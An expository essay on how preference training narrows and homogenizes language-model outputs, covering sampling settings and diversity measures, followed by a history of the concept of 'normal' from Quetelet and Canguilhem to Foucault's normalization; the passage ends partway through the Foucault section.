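# Preference Training, Narrower Output and the Idea of the Normal

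## What is preference training, and what does it mean to narrow a model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that sell such models as assistants train them in stages. In one stage, called preference training, the model learns to give the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Models tend to give less varied answers after this training, and models from different companies often answer alike. Some critics call this normalization, a word with a long history in medicine, statistics and the philosophy of power.

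The standard illustration is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave to 25 language models fifty times each. A writer could compare time to almost anything. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with fifteen more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a sculptor, appeared in 138. A model without assistant training can answer quite differently. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, took a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been trained for chat and gave it the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Its completions ranged from a rubber band to a worm.

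### A distribution over answers

A language model does not store an answer to each question. As Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set out, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given all the text so far. Multiplying these along the length of an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

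A program produces text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Fifty answers to one prompt are fifty draws from the same distribution, so their variety is an estimate of how spread out that distribution is.

Two settings change how tokens are drawn without changing the model. Temperature, written T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model has only three possible answers, each one token long: river with probability 0.5, thief with 0.3 and weaver with 0.2. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 river rises to 0.66 and weaver falls to 0.11. At T = 2 the three move closer together, to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As T approaches zero, the model gives only its mode, the most probable answer. The other setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total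 probability reaches p and discards the rest.

These settings affect the measurements considerably. Fortier and colleagues tested a lightly fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on metaphors for five topics and recorded how often the most common metaphor appeared. Its average share was 39% at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, the values Jiang and colleagues had used. The share fell to 28% at temperature 1.2 and rose to 48% at top-p 0.7. Comparing two models therefore means little unless the settings match. Users also can't simply keep raising the temperature for more variety, since Jiang and colleagues note that high values tend to produce incoherent text.

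The prompt also matters, which qualifies the rubber band and worm examples. When Fortier and colleagues put the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening, the same Llama model, with no further training, compared time to a river in 87% of its completions. A model without instruction training usually needs a specially worded prompt to do a task at all, and that wording can produce or remove the effect under study.

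### From base model to preference training

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Its target is a distribution, so if half the writers continue a sentence one way and half another way, the model does best by giving each continuation a probability of one half. It is not trained to treat a prompt as a request. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web.

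The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, corrects this by training the model further on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of this stage and those that follow. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers, and the training set came to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The model learned to imitate the answers one token at a time. After this stage, a model asked for the capital of France will typically reply that it is Paris.

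A model does not learn from imitation what makes one acceptable answer better than another, so the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, in which one answer is ranked above another. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer to a prompt a single score, higher for the answers that contractors had preferred.

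In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers normally add a penalty that grows as the model becomes less like the reference model, the version that entered this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

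The reward model scores answers one at a time, so an answer's score doesn't depend on how much it differs from other answers to the same prompt. The preferences used in training also belong to particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

Training recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, which used roughly a million instruction examples, then a million preference pairs, then a short round of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Some developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and distil them into one. Comparing a base model with a finished product therefore measures the combined effect of all the training stages,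 not of preference training alone.

Models released with their intermediate versions allow a finer comparison. Fortier and colleagues print sample answers to the time prompt from four such models, each after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final round. All twelve answers compare time to a river. That is one sample per version on one notoriously repetitive prompt, but in these samples the river appears before the model's own preference training began. I don't think this entirely rules out preference training as a cause of narrowing.

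In supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 learned to imitate examples that came largely from other companies' finished models, including GPT-4o, so it may have learned raters' preferences indirectly through those models.

### Three ways to measure variety

Two answers can differ in wording, in meaning, or in the idea they express. "Time is a river that carries us off" and "the hours are a current, and we drift" share almost no words but express the same idea.

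Measures of wording count how many words or phrases recur across a set of answers. One common score, Self-BLEU, compares each answer with the others for overlapping phrases. Such measures take little compute, but answers that say the same thing in different words can easily score as diverse. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) separated diversity of form from diversity of content by asking crowdworkers to vary their wording in every set of answers but their content in only some. A good measure of content diversity should distinguish the two kinds of set. On commonsense writing tasks, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that content-based measures were consistently more accurate than those based on word overlap.

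Measures of meaning usually rely on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, placed so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score near 0. Researchers embed all the answers to a prompt and average the score over every pair. Whether they measure wording or meaning affects the result. Fortier and colleagues found that, across prompts, embedding similarity correlated with Self-BLEU at only 0.19 to 0.40, depending on the model.

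Similarity scores are easy to misread. Jiang and colleagues report that answers from one model to one prompt typically have an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. They offer the random pairs only as a guide to the scale, and they are right to be cautious, because those answers mostly respond to different prompts and share no topic. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. An average of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a fair number of distinct ideas. Neither paper includes human answers to the same prompts, which would settle how narrow the models' answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but left out the results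 because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

The most direct approach is to count distinct ideas, which requires a person or a model to decide when two answers are the same. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how the benchmark NoveltyBench does this. Annotators judged 1,100 pairs of answers from the standpoint of a user who had already seen one of them. A classifier trained on most of those judgments sorts new answers into groups, and the score is the number of groups.

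A plain count gives an idea that turns up once the same weight as one that turns up forty times. The effective number of answers avoids this. It starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next draw is, and takes the exponential:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and N = exp(H)

For the model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322. They sum to 1.03, and exp(1.03) is about 2.8. Three equally likely answers would give exactly 3, and one certain answer would give 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the model's 2.8 to 2.3. The idea comes from ecology. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a habitat with an effective number h is as diverse as one with h equally abundant species.

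*The Vendi Score* (2022) extends the effective number to answers that are partly alike. It divides the table of similarities between all n answers by n and computes the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), most measures in this family can be read as an effective number of distinct items. But they also have the problem with the scale. For one river answer and one thief answer with a cosine similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, and the score is about 1.5, although a reader would count two ideas.

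Even when ideas are labelled by content, the effective number depends on what counts as an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 6.23 effective comparisons when they counted every comparison in their 750 answers, 132 of which offered a choice of several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and the river's share was 85.1%. An effective number near two can mean two equally popular answers or, as here, one dominant answer and some rare ones, so readers also need the top answer's share to interpret it.

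### Narrowing, convergence and homogenization

Narrowing is a fall in the variety of answers that one model gives to the same prompt. Convergence is when different models give similar answers to the same prompt. Homogenization is when texts by different human writers become more alike.

Narrowing and convergence can occur separately. Suppose one model always answers "river" and another always answers "thief". Each has an effective number of 1, the minimum, but the two never agree, and a user who consults both gets two ideas. Now suppose both models give the same three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Neither is especially narrow, with an effective number of 2.8 each, but the pool's effective number is also 2.8, so the second model adds nothing to the range. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish narrowing from convergence by measuring diversity within each model, between models,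 and in the whole pool, a division they also take from ecology.

Showing homogenization requires different evidence, namely a comparison of writing by people who did and did not use a model. Jiang and colleagues worry that repeated exposure to similar outputs will make human thought more uniform, but they measure only model outputs and how people rate them. They do not test whether people who read those outputs go on to write alike. The terminology can also be confusing, since Fortier and colleagues use "convergence" for the answers of a single model, which is narrowing in the sense above.

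The word "norm" is similarly ambiguous. A statistical norm is what is usual in a population, while a prescriptive norm is what somebody requires. A base model learns what is usual in a body of text, and preference training then pushes it toward what a group of raters approved. Critics who speak of normalizing power, a term from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, mean power that works by measuring people against a norm and moving them toward it. A fall in the effective number from 2.8 to 1.9 measures a loss of variety in text, which may be what these critics are describing or may only share the name.

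## How did "normal" come to mean both usual and right?

For most of its history "normal" was a term in geometry. The Latin *norma* is a carpenter's T-square, and a normal line stands at right angles to another. People did not apply the word to one another before the nineteenth century, according to a *New Statesman* review of the historian Sarah Chaney's first book. Even the geometrical sense combined a fact with a standard, because whether a wall stands at right angles to the floor is a fact, and the builder wants it to.

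The philosopher Ian Hacking tells the best-known history of the modern word "normal" in *The Taming of Chance*. In the chapter *The normal state* (1990), he dates the word's present meaning to the 1820s, when physicians used it as the opposite of "pathological". The contrast soon spread far beyond medicine.

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and physician, had already examined the same episode in his 1943 medical thesis, later reissued as *The Normal and the Pathological* with additions from 1963 to 1966. Hacking asked how one word came to both describe and evaluate, while Canguilhem asked whether medicine could do without the evaluation and concluded that it could not.

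### Disease as too much or too little

In *The Normal and the Pathological*, Canguilhem describes two views of disease from older medicine. In one, disease is a thing that enters the body, such as a worm or a demon, and a cure drives it out. In the other, which comes from the Hippocratic writings of ancient Greece, disease upsets the balance of the whole person, and the body then works toward a new balance. In both views, a sick body differs in kind from a healthy one.

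The French physician François-Joseph-Victor Broussais rejected this. He held that every disease consists "in the excess or lack of excitation in the various tissues", above or below a normal degree. In his view, a diseased organ does what a healthy one does, but too much or too little. Health and disease then lie on a single scale, and treatment means moving the patient back toward the normal part of it.

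Claude Bernard, a French physiologist of the next generation, had much better evidence for this idea than Broussais did. He showed that the body makes its own sugar and that healthy blood always contains some. The kidneys pass sugar into the urine only when its level in the blood rises above a threshold. On Bernard's account, diabetes raises the amount of sugar in the blood but adds no new substance to it, and a laboratory can measure the increase.

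Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism, carried the idea from medicine into politics. Positivism holds that science should look for regular laws among observable events, not hidden causes. Comte read Broussais in 1828 and turned his claim about tissues into a general principle. He reasoned that experiments on living things are crude because changing one part disturbs all the others, and that illness provides a gentler experiment, in which the body departs slowly from its normal state and often returns to it.

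Comte then extended the principle to society, which he called the collective organism. Since a society is more complex than a single body, he expected its disorders to be more varied and more frequent. He saw revolutions as society's diseases and thought a scientist could learn from them how a healthy society works.

Calling a revolution pathological implies that society has a healthy state to return to. But Comte also believed in progress, so for him the normal state of society lay at least partly in the future. In *The Taming of Chance*, Hacking credits Comte with partly inventing a lasting tension between "the normal as existing average, and the normal as figure of perfection".

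Neither Broussais nor Comte explained how to find the normal degree. Comte insisted that physicians should establish the normal state and its limits before studying disease, but Canguilhem points out that he gave no criterion for recognizing it. Comte tried to define the limits by appealing to a "harmony" between influences inside and outside the organism. Canguilhem considered that idea more aesthetic and moral than scientific, and he seems right, because "harmony" is an evaluation and Comte's theory needed a measurement.

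### Quetelet's average man

From the 1820s European governments published large tables of births, deaths, crimes and suicides, and the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed that many of the totals changed little from year to year. In the 1830s he introduced the "average man", an imaginary person with a population's average height, weight and even tendency to commit crime.

His mathematics came from astronomy. An astronomer who measures the position of a star many times gets slightly different readings. Each reading xᵢ is the true position μ plus an error eᵢ:

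xᵢ = μ + eᵢ

Small errors are common and large ones are rare, so the readings form a bell-shaped curve around μ:

f(x) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread that got its name only after Quetelet's time. About 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of μ, and about 95% within two. Averaging the readings cancels most of the errors, so the average is a good estimate of the star's position.

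In 1844 Quetelet applied the same curve to single measurements of many different people, a step that Hacking considers more important than his idea of the average man. One example was the chest measurements of more than 5,700 Scottish soldiers, which clustered around 40 inches. Quetelet argued that an unskilled person who measured one soldier thousands of times would produce a similar spread. The soldiers varied as if they were all imperfect copies of one man.

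The formula is the same in both cases, but μ now refers to a different sort of thing. The star has a position whether or not anybody measures it, but there is no original soldier whom the others copy badly, and a man with a 36-inch chest is not a mistake. Hacking writes that Quetelet "transformed the mean into a real quantity". Theodore Porter, a historian of statistics, goes a little further in *Life on the Bell Curve* (2004), an interview with Paul Fleming, saying that Quetelet made the average man more real than the actual people who make up the distribution.

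Quetelet got from "usual" to "right" by treating the centre of the bell curve as the true value, which made everyone away from the centre wrong by some amount. This was a bad inference, because a bell curve appears whenever many small, independent causes add together. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the centre is a target. Quetelet also had few examples of human traits that followed the curve, as Hacking notes.

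Porter describes several other reasons Quetelet admired the average. Individuals swing between passion and indifference, or between radical and conservative politics, while the average remains moderate. This appealed to Quetelet, who had seen the Belgian Revolution of 1830 threaten his scientific plans. He also borrowed Aristotle's idea that virtue lies between two vices, and he believed that averaging removes the quirks and defects of individuals, which would make the mean beautiful.

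Quetelet was a political reformer. He argued that a society's laws, schools and economy produce a predictable number of crimes, and that the criminal merely carries out what social conditions have prepared. He therefore thought governments should treat legislation as an experiment, for example by opening schools to people who had none and then checking whether crime fell. He saw less variety as a sign of progress, and according to Porter he hoped that such experiments would create a new normal state "with narrower bounds of variation".

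### Galton's ranking

Francis Galton, the British scientist who coined the word "eugenics", kept Quetelet's curve and changed its moral. The difference is easy to express with a standard score, which gives a person's distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Quetelet cared only about the size of z, so he saw people with z = 2 and z = −2 as equally far from the true type and considered both extremes faults. Galton, who cared about the sign, drew curves of ability with "genius" at one end and "idiots and imbeciles" at the other. On this scale, a person with z = 2 stands above roughly 98% of the population, and a person with z = 0 is mediocre.

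Galton wanted gifted families to have more children and people he ranked low to have fewer. According to Porter, he said that statisticians who cared only about averages were praising mediocrity. He was not entirely consistent about averages, though. He made composite photographs by briefly exposing several faces on a single plate, and he claimed, as Quetelet might have, that the resulting average was usually more beautiful than the faces that went into it.

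Ranking people this way had severe political consequences. *Notes on the History of Normality* (2006) connects the work of Quetelet and Galton with the later eugenics movement, and traces that movement to the killing of thousands of disabled people under Nazi occupation. The connection is one of ideas. Both men taught their readers to think of a person first in terms of where they fall on a statistical curve, although Quetelet's own programme was about schools and laws.

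In *Enforcing Normalcy* (1995), Lennard Davis, an American scholar of literature and disability, used this history to contrast an ideal with a norm. He argued that before the nineteenth century, Europeans compared bodies with an ideal. One of his examples is the Greek painter Zeuxis, who according to legend combined the best features of several models to paint a perfect woman. No living woman had that body, and nobody expected one to. Because everybody fell short of the ideal, falling short did not set anyone apart.

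Most people meet a norm, so those who don't are a minority, and others can ask what is wrong with them. In Davis's view, Galton then made this worse by adding a scale on which people should try to rank high as well as avoid deviating. A modern person can therefore fail either by being too unusual or by not being good enough.

Davis contrasts the ideal with the statistical norm. An ideal is openly a value judgment, but it may put little pressure on people because nobody can reach it. A statistical norm can be much more demanding, even though it sounds neutral. A plain opposition between facts and values misses this difference. Davis's contrast is probably too neat as history, since older societies also mocked and excluded people with unusual bodies. It works better as a description of two ways to judge people, which can exist side by side.

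### When did people start wanting to be normal?

In *Normality: A Critical Genealogy* (2017), the historians Peter Cryle and Elizabeth Stephens argue that the normal became something to aspire to long after Quetelet drew his curve, rather than almost at once, as the story so far suggests. For more than a century, they say, "normal" remained a scientific term, used mainly in medicine for general health and the orderly working of organs. It entered everyday speech only in the middle of the twentieth century.

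In an interview with the journal *History of the Human Sciences*, Cryle explained that Galton and his contemporaries could use "mediocre" as a synonym for "normal". Nobody could do that once the normal had become an ideal, which he thinks happened around 1950, especially in the United States. Until then, being normal meant being approximately healthy or occupying a certain place on a scale. *James Bennett reviews 'Normality'* notes that the word entered common use just when Alfred Kinsey published his 1948 report on male sexuality. Kinsey described sexual behaviour as a continuum and rejected a simple division between normal and abnormal, but he could not control how the public used his figures.

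Cryle and Stephens also found that "abnormal" is a much younger concept than "normal", though they had expected the two to appear together. French medical writers discussed the normal from about 1820 with no notion of the abnormal. They wrote of the anomalous, but that meant something else. The abnormal appeared some 60 or 70 years later, in psychiatry and the study of sexuality.

These findings change the dates in Hacking's argument more than the argument itself. Comte thought of the normal as a perfection still to come, but few people outside philosophy were trying to live up to it. The tension Hacking describes existed in theory for about a century before it shaped how ordinary people judged themselves. Hacking himself places the effect late, calling "normal" one of the most powerful ideological tools "of the twentieth century".

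Hacking thought that the word "normal" owed its power to its double use. A doctor who tells parents that their child's height is normal both reports a frequency and reassures them, and parents rarely separate the two. The blog Understanding Society, in *Ian Hacking on chance as worldview* (2013), quotes his summary of the larger change, in which "a model of normal people with laws of dispersion" replaced the older idea of human nature. Hacking adds that people who dislike being pathological try to become normal, which then changes what is normal.

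Statistical language can also help unusual people. Porter points out that Quetelet, and later the sociologist Émile Durkheim, used averages to present crime as a regular feature of society, normal from the collective point of view even when everybody condemns the criminal. Gay organizations similarly used Kinsey's figure of 10% to argue that something so common could hardly be contrary to nature. Porter considers the figure very high, because Kinsey used a broad definition and depended on people who were willing to be interviewed at length. Arguments of this kind treat what is common as acceptable, so they don't help people whose condition is truly rare.

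Cryle came to think that the contradictions in "normal" strengthen it, though critics have often hoped that exposing them would weaken it. Someone who objects that the average is not especially good can be told that normal means healthy, while someone who objects to the moral judgment can be told that it is only a statistic. He and Stephens set out to demolish the concept but ended up ambivalent, because they found uses of it that people could not easily give up.

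### A pulse of 40

Canguilhem agreed that "normal" has two meanings, but he did not think this was a confusion to clear up. He thought that the evaluative meaning came first and that medicine could not exist without it. He argues that life itself makes the biological normal "a concept of value and not a concept of statistical reality".

Canguilhem begins with the single scale that Broussais and Bernard had defended. Words such as "excess" and "lack" look quantitative, yet they make sense only in relation to a level that somebody or something requires. A laboratory can report the calcium in a blood sample to several decimal places, but Canguilhem argues that the number has no medical value until someone connects it with a clinic, where a patient with such blood may develop tetany or remain well. He takes another example from the physician Henry Sigerist. White blood cells increase both at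 the start of an infection and during digestion. The increase may be the same, but only the person with the infection is ill.

Resting pulse illustrates the difference between these thinkers. Suppose resting pulse in some population follows a bell curve with a mean of 70 beats a minute and a standard deviation of 10. A woman with a pulse of 40 has a standard score of −3, and only about one person in 740 has a slower pulse.

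On Broussais's scale, she has too little of something. Quetelet would call her a large deviation from the type, and Galton would first ask which end of the scale is the good one. None of these approaches establishes whether she is well. Canguilhem repeats a report, also from Sigerist, that Napoleon had a pulse of about 40 even in good health. The argument is that 40 is normal for a person whose heart meets every demand on it at that rate.

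Now suppose a man has a resting pulse of exactly 70, which puts him at the centre of Quetelet's curve, but his heart cannot beat any faster. He has a heart problem even though his resting pulse is average. When he climbs a flight of stairs, his heart cannot supply the extra blood his muscles need, and he has to stop.

The two differ in what their hearts can do when circumstances change, which a single reading can't show. This is why Canguilhem, in a later essay also called *The Normal and the Pathological*, sides with Sigerist and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who wanted to compare each person with themselves in different situations. What is normal varies from person to person, but Canguilhem insists that for any one person the difference between being well and being ill is absolute, so this comparison does not make health a matter of opinion.

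On this account, averages are still useful as evidence about health, even though they do not define it. A doctor who finds a pulse of 40, well below average, has good reason to order more tests, because many people with such a slow pulse have heart disease.

### Does frequency make a norm, or follow from one?

Canguilhem took another objection to Quetelet from the sociologist Maurice Halbwachs. Quetelet had treated human heights much like measurements of a star's position, with a natural type at the centre and accidental departures around it. Halbwachs, who wrote a study of Quetelet before the First World War, replied that height is social as well as biological, because it depends on what people eat, how early they start heavy work, how they are housed and whom they marry. These influences act on whole classes and regions together, so they are not the many small, independent accidents that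 Quetelet's reasoning required.

Later changes in height support Halbwachs on this point. The average height of men in much of Europe rose by around ten centimetres between the late nineteenth century and the late twentieth. Because the average changed so much within a few generations, the earlier figure is far more likely to have reflected the diet and illnesses of the time than a height that nature intended.

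From this, Canguilhem proposed more generally that a trait may be frequent because it is normal, meaning that it suits the way of life a group has adopted, whereas people tend to assume that it is normal because it is frequent. His clearest case was the average length of life. A society that spends money on clean water, infant care and safe work will have a higher average than one that does not, so the average reflects how much a society values life as well as biology.

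The argument is strong against Quetelet, but Canguilhem's formula needs a qualification. Tooth decay is common in many populations and suits no one's way of life. Poor people in the nineteenth century were often short because they could not get enough food, not because they had chosen shortness as a norm. A frequent trait can reflect what people value, what someone else has imposed on them, or simply a shortage. Finding out which applies requires studying how the trait became frequent, because its frequency is compatible with all three.

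### Health as the ability to set new norms

Canguilhem defined health by normativity rather than by the average. In everyday English, a "normative" statement applies a standard to something. Canguilhem used the word in a stronger sense, for the activity of establishing standards. A healthy organism can change how it functions when its surroundings change, as the heart does when a person moves to a high altitude. In the later essay, he writes that a person is truly healthy only when "capable of several norms, when he is more than normal".

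Health in this sense includes a margin for failure, and Canguilhem calls it the luxury of being able to fall ill and recover. For him, a sick organism still has norms and may follow them very regularly, but it has fewer of them and they work only under restricted conditions. Goldstein, who had treated soldiers with brain injuries, described such patients as living in a "shrunken" environment. Many kept their surroundings in strict order because even a small disturbance could overwhelm them.

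The man whose pulse stays at 70 could move to a ground-floor flat, walk slowly and have his shopping delivered. He would be comfortable and free of symptoms, and a monitor would record a steady pulse. But that steadiness would depend on avoiding stairs for the rest of his life. For Canguilhem, therefore, regular behaviour under unvarying conditions does not prove health and can be a sign of illness.

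Canguilhem applied similar reasoning to whole species. According to the biologist Georges Teissier, every wild species includes some unusual individuals that carry mutant genes. Selection tends to preserve the common form while conditions are stable, but when they become critical, one of the unusual forms may be the one that survives. A species that has become fixed in a single rigid form has lost these alternatives, and Canguilhem adds that such species tend to be near extinction.

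This gives Canguilhem an argument against defining the normal as the average. If every departure from the average were pathological, a mutant form that spread until it became the most common would go from pathological to normal, even though only its frequency had changed. To avoid that absurdity, he says, we have to admit that the successful mutant was already normal in some other sense before it became common.

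He therefore distinguished an anomaly from an abnormality, which is a difference that makes life worse. "Anomaly" comes from a Greek word for unevenness and only describes a difference. We can't tell which of the two a difference is by examining it alone, because the answer depends on the person's surroundings and what they have to do there. Colour blindness, for example, matters a great deal to someone who has to read coloured signals and very little to most other people.

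In *A review of "Normality"*, Solomon describes Bengkala, a village in Bali where a hereditary form of deafness has persisted for generations. Only a small part of the population is deaf, but everyone knows the local sign language, and deaf and hearing people marry one another freely. Solomon concludes that the unusual becomes a norm when it is frequent enough. Canguilhem's distinction suggests a different reading. Deaf people are still a minority in Bengkala, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation. The difference there is that the hearing majority has learned to sign.

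One objection to Canguilhem's account is that it makes health subjective. *Georges Canguilhem on Sex Determination and the Normativity of Life* (Moya-Diez and Vagelli, 2022) places this objection in a wider dispute in the philosophy of medicine. Naturalists hold that disease is an objective matter, or at least a statistical one, while normativists hold that it is a condition we disvalue. Christopher Boorse, a prominent naturalist, criticized Canguilhem for basing health on individual preference. Moya-Diez and Vagelli reply that the value judgments Canguilhem had in mind do not need a conscious judge. Nobody decides that blood should clot or that a wound should scar. An organism that reacts in these ways is not indifferent to its own condition, and Canguilhem thought that values begin with this lack of indifference.

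That reply deals with the charge of mere preference, but an organism's reactions sometimes harm it. In an autoimmune disease, the body attacks its own tissues with the same mechanisms that protect it from infection, so we cannot infer what is good for an organism from how it reacts. Canguilhem could answer that such a disease narrows the range of conditions in which the patient can live. This seems the better test, and it needs no claim about what the organism prefers. However, it is harder to apply than an average, because a doctor would have to know how the patient would cope in situations that have not yet occurred.

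### Norms that people impose

Canguilhem returned to the subject in the 1960s and concluded that societies do not have norms in the way that organisms do, so he rejected Comte's comparison between a society and a living body. A lizard shows its needs and norms by living successfully in its habitat, and it makes no sense to ask whether the lizard agrees with them. In a society, if even one person challenges a rule, that shows the rule does not belong to the whole. Canguilhem infers that a social norm is never internal to a society in the way that body temperature is internal to an animal. Some people set the norm, and others may have reasons to resist it.

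*Normal*, an NYU Press entry on the word in disability studies, opens with Canguilhem's explanation that a norm, like the T-square, is something people use to straighten or square, and so "to impose a requirement on an existence". The entry applies this idea to disabled people, whose bodies and behaviour others measure against expected standards. A building with stairs and no ramp imposes such a requirement because wheelchair users cannot get in, even if its architect never thought about them.

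Canguilhem held that the abnormal comes second in logic but first in practice, because a requirement presupposes something that does not yet meet it. The word "abnormal" takes its meaning from "normal", but people introduce a norm only when some existing variety has begun to seem like disorder to them. For example, regional spellings of a word are merely different until schools adopt one of them. The others then become mistakes, although no one has changed how they write.

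Canguilhem traced the popular use of "normal" to the vocabularies of two institutions, the school and the hospital. France founded its first *école normale*, a college to train teachers in a standard method, during the Revolution. Standard weights and measures date from the same period. In each case officials replaced varied local practices with a single one, usually for sensible reasons. A common measure makes trade easier, and a common curriculum lets pupils move between schools.

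Canguilhem did not think sensible reasons settled the matter. He noted that the word "normal" appeared in French in 1759 and "normalized" in 1834. He argued that between those dates a rising class had gained the power to decide what the social norms were, and to present its own use of them as the function they serve for everybody. He said rather little about how that power worked day to day in a classroom or a hospital ward. Michel Foucault, whom he had examined for the teaching qualification in philosophy in 1951, went on to study this.

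## What did Foucault mean by normalization?

Foucault used "normalization" to mean exercising power by comparing people with a standard, ranking them by how close they come to it, and pushing them closer. In 1978 he added a second sense, which starts from statistics about a population. The two senses differ enough that critics who borrow the word can mean quite different things.

Foucault (1977) gave the main account of the first sense in *Discipline and Punish*, published in French in 1975. The book is a history of the prison, but much of it concerns schools, barracks and workshops. Foucault called their methods "discipline" and thought the penal system had gradually adopted them. He credited the success of discipline to three simple instruments: hierarchical observation, in which superiors watch subordinates; normalizing judgement; and the examination, which combines the two.

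### How normalizing judgement works

The institutions that Foucault studied punished much smaller things than courts do, many of which no law mentioned. In 1809 one workshop owner marked workers down for half a day if they left for more than five minutes without warning him. Prussian infantry regulations called for the "greatest severity" toward a soldier who had not learned to handle his rifle correctly. Such a soldier had failed to reach the required level without doing anything forbidden.

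Punishment often meant more practice. A pupil who forgot the previous day's catechism had to learn it perfectly and repeat it the next day. The Brothers of the Christian Schools, a French teaching order, also used rewards, and gave both privileges and penances a value in points. A child given a penance worth six points could use a privilege worth ten to cancel it and keep the remaining four. Each pupil therefore had a running point total, which made pupils easy to compare.

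The École Militaire, an eighteenth-century French military school, made the comparison visible in its uniforms. The best pupils wore silver epaulettes, the good ones red silk and silver, the mediocre ones red wool and the bad ones brown wool. Below them was a "shameful" class, whose members wore sackcloth and lived apart. Officers reported on the pupils often, and any pupil could move up or down. The school hoped to empty the shameful class by reforming the boys in it.

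From cases like these Foucault drew five operations. Normalizing judgement, he wrote, "compares, differentiates, hierarchizes, homogenizes, excludes". At the École Militaire they worked roughly as follows:

- Comparing: officers judged each boy's conduct alongside that of all the others.
- Differentiating: they told the boys apart by how each stood in relation to a common rule.
- Ranking: they gave these differences a value, and treated a boy's place as evidence of his character and abilities as well as of what he had done.
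- Homogenizing: they pressed every boy, in the top class as much as the bottom one, to conform to the same model of obedience and attention.
- Excluding: they drew an outer limit, beyond which a boy counted as abnormal and not merely as a poor pupil.

Foucault contrasted each operation with the work of a court. A judge decides whether a written law permits or forbids an act, and can convict someone of theft without comparing the thief's honesty with the neighbours'. A teacher who ranks a class has to compare all the pupils, including those who have done nothing wrong.

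### How can one power make people alike and tell them apart?

Foucault thought that homogenizing and differentiating depend on each other, even though they seem to work against each other. He wrote that the power of normalization "imposes homogeneity; but it individualizes by making it possible to measure ...".

Suppose a school expects 20 correct answers on a test, and three pupils give 18, 12 and 5. The teacher can record them as 2, 8 and 15 answers short only because they are held to a common standard, and can then set each a different amount of extra work. After some months of drill they score 19, 17 and 15. The gap between the best and worst scores has fallen from 13 to 4, so the pupils have become more alike, yet each still has a score, a rank and a prescribed remedy.

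This is a limited kind of individuality. If the pupil who scored 12 draws beautifully, the test doesn't show it. Her record distinguishes her from her classmates only by how far she falls short of what the school expects of all of them. The record leaves out what Canguilhem called normativity, the capacity to set new norms of one's own.

Normalizing judgement also doesn't have to make everyone the same. Foucault says it makes differences useful "by fitting them one to another". The École Militaire sorted its pupils partly by what they would be good for after they left. A group can also lose variety without normalization in this sense, for example because everyone buys the same cheap shoes.

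Foucault thought this kind of power suits a society whose members are equal before the law. Older societies distinguished people by birth, privilege and affiliation. Once everyone belongs to one group under one set of rules, measuring them against a norm can bring back fine distinctions between them without giving anyone a different legal status.

### Starting from a population

Foucault often used the control of disease to explain forms of power. *What's In a Norm?* (Kelly, 2019), a survey of everything Foucault wrote about norms, describes two of his examples. Medieval towns expelled lepers, which only divided people into two groups. Plague spread too fast for expulsion to work, so officials closed the town and repeatedly inspected every household and person for signs of infection. The plague town was Foucault's model for discipline.

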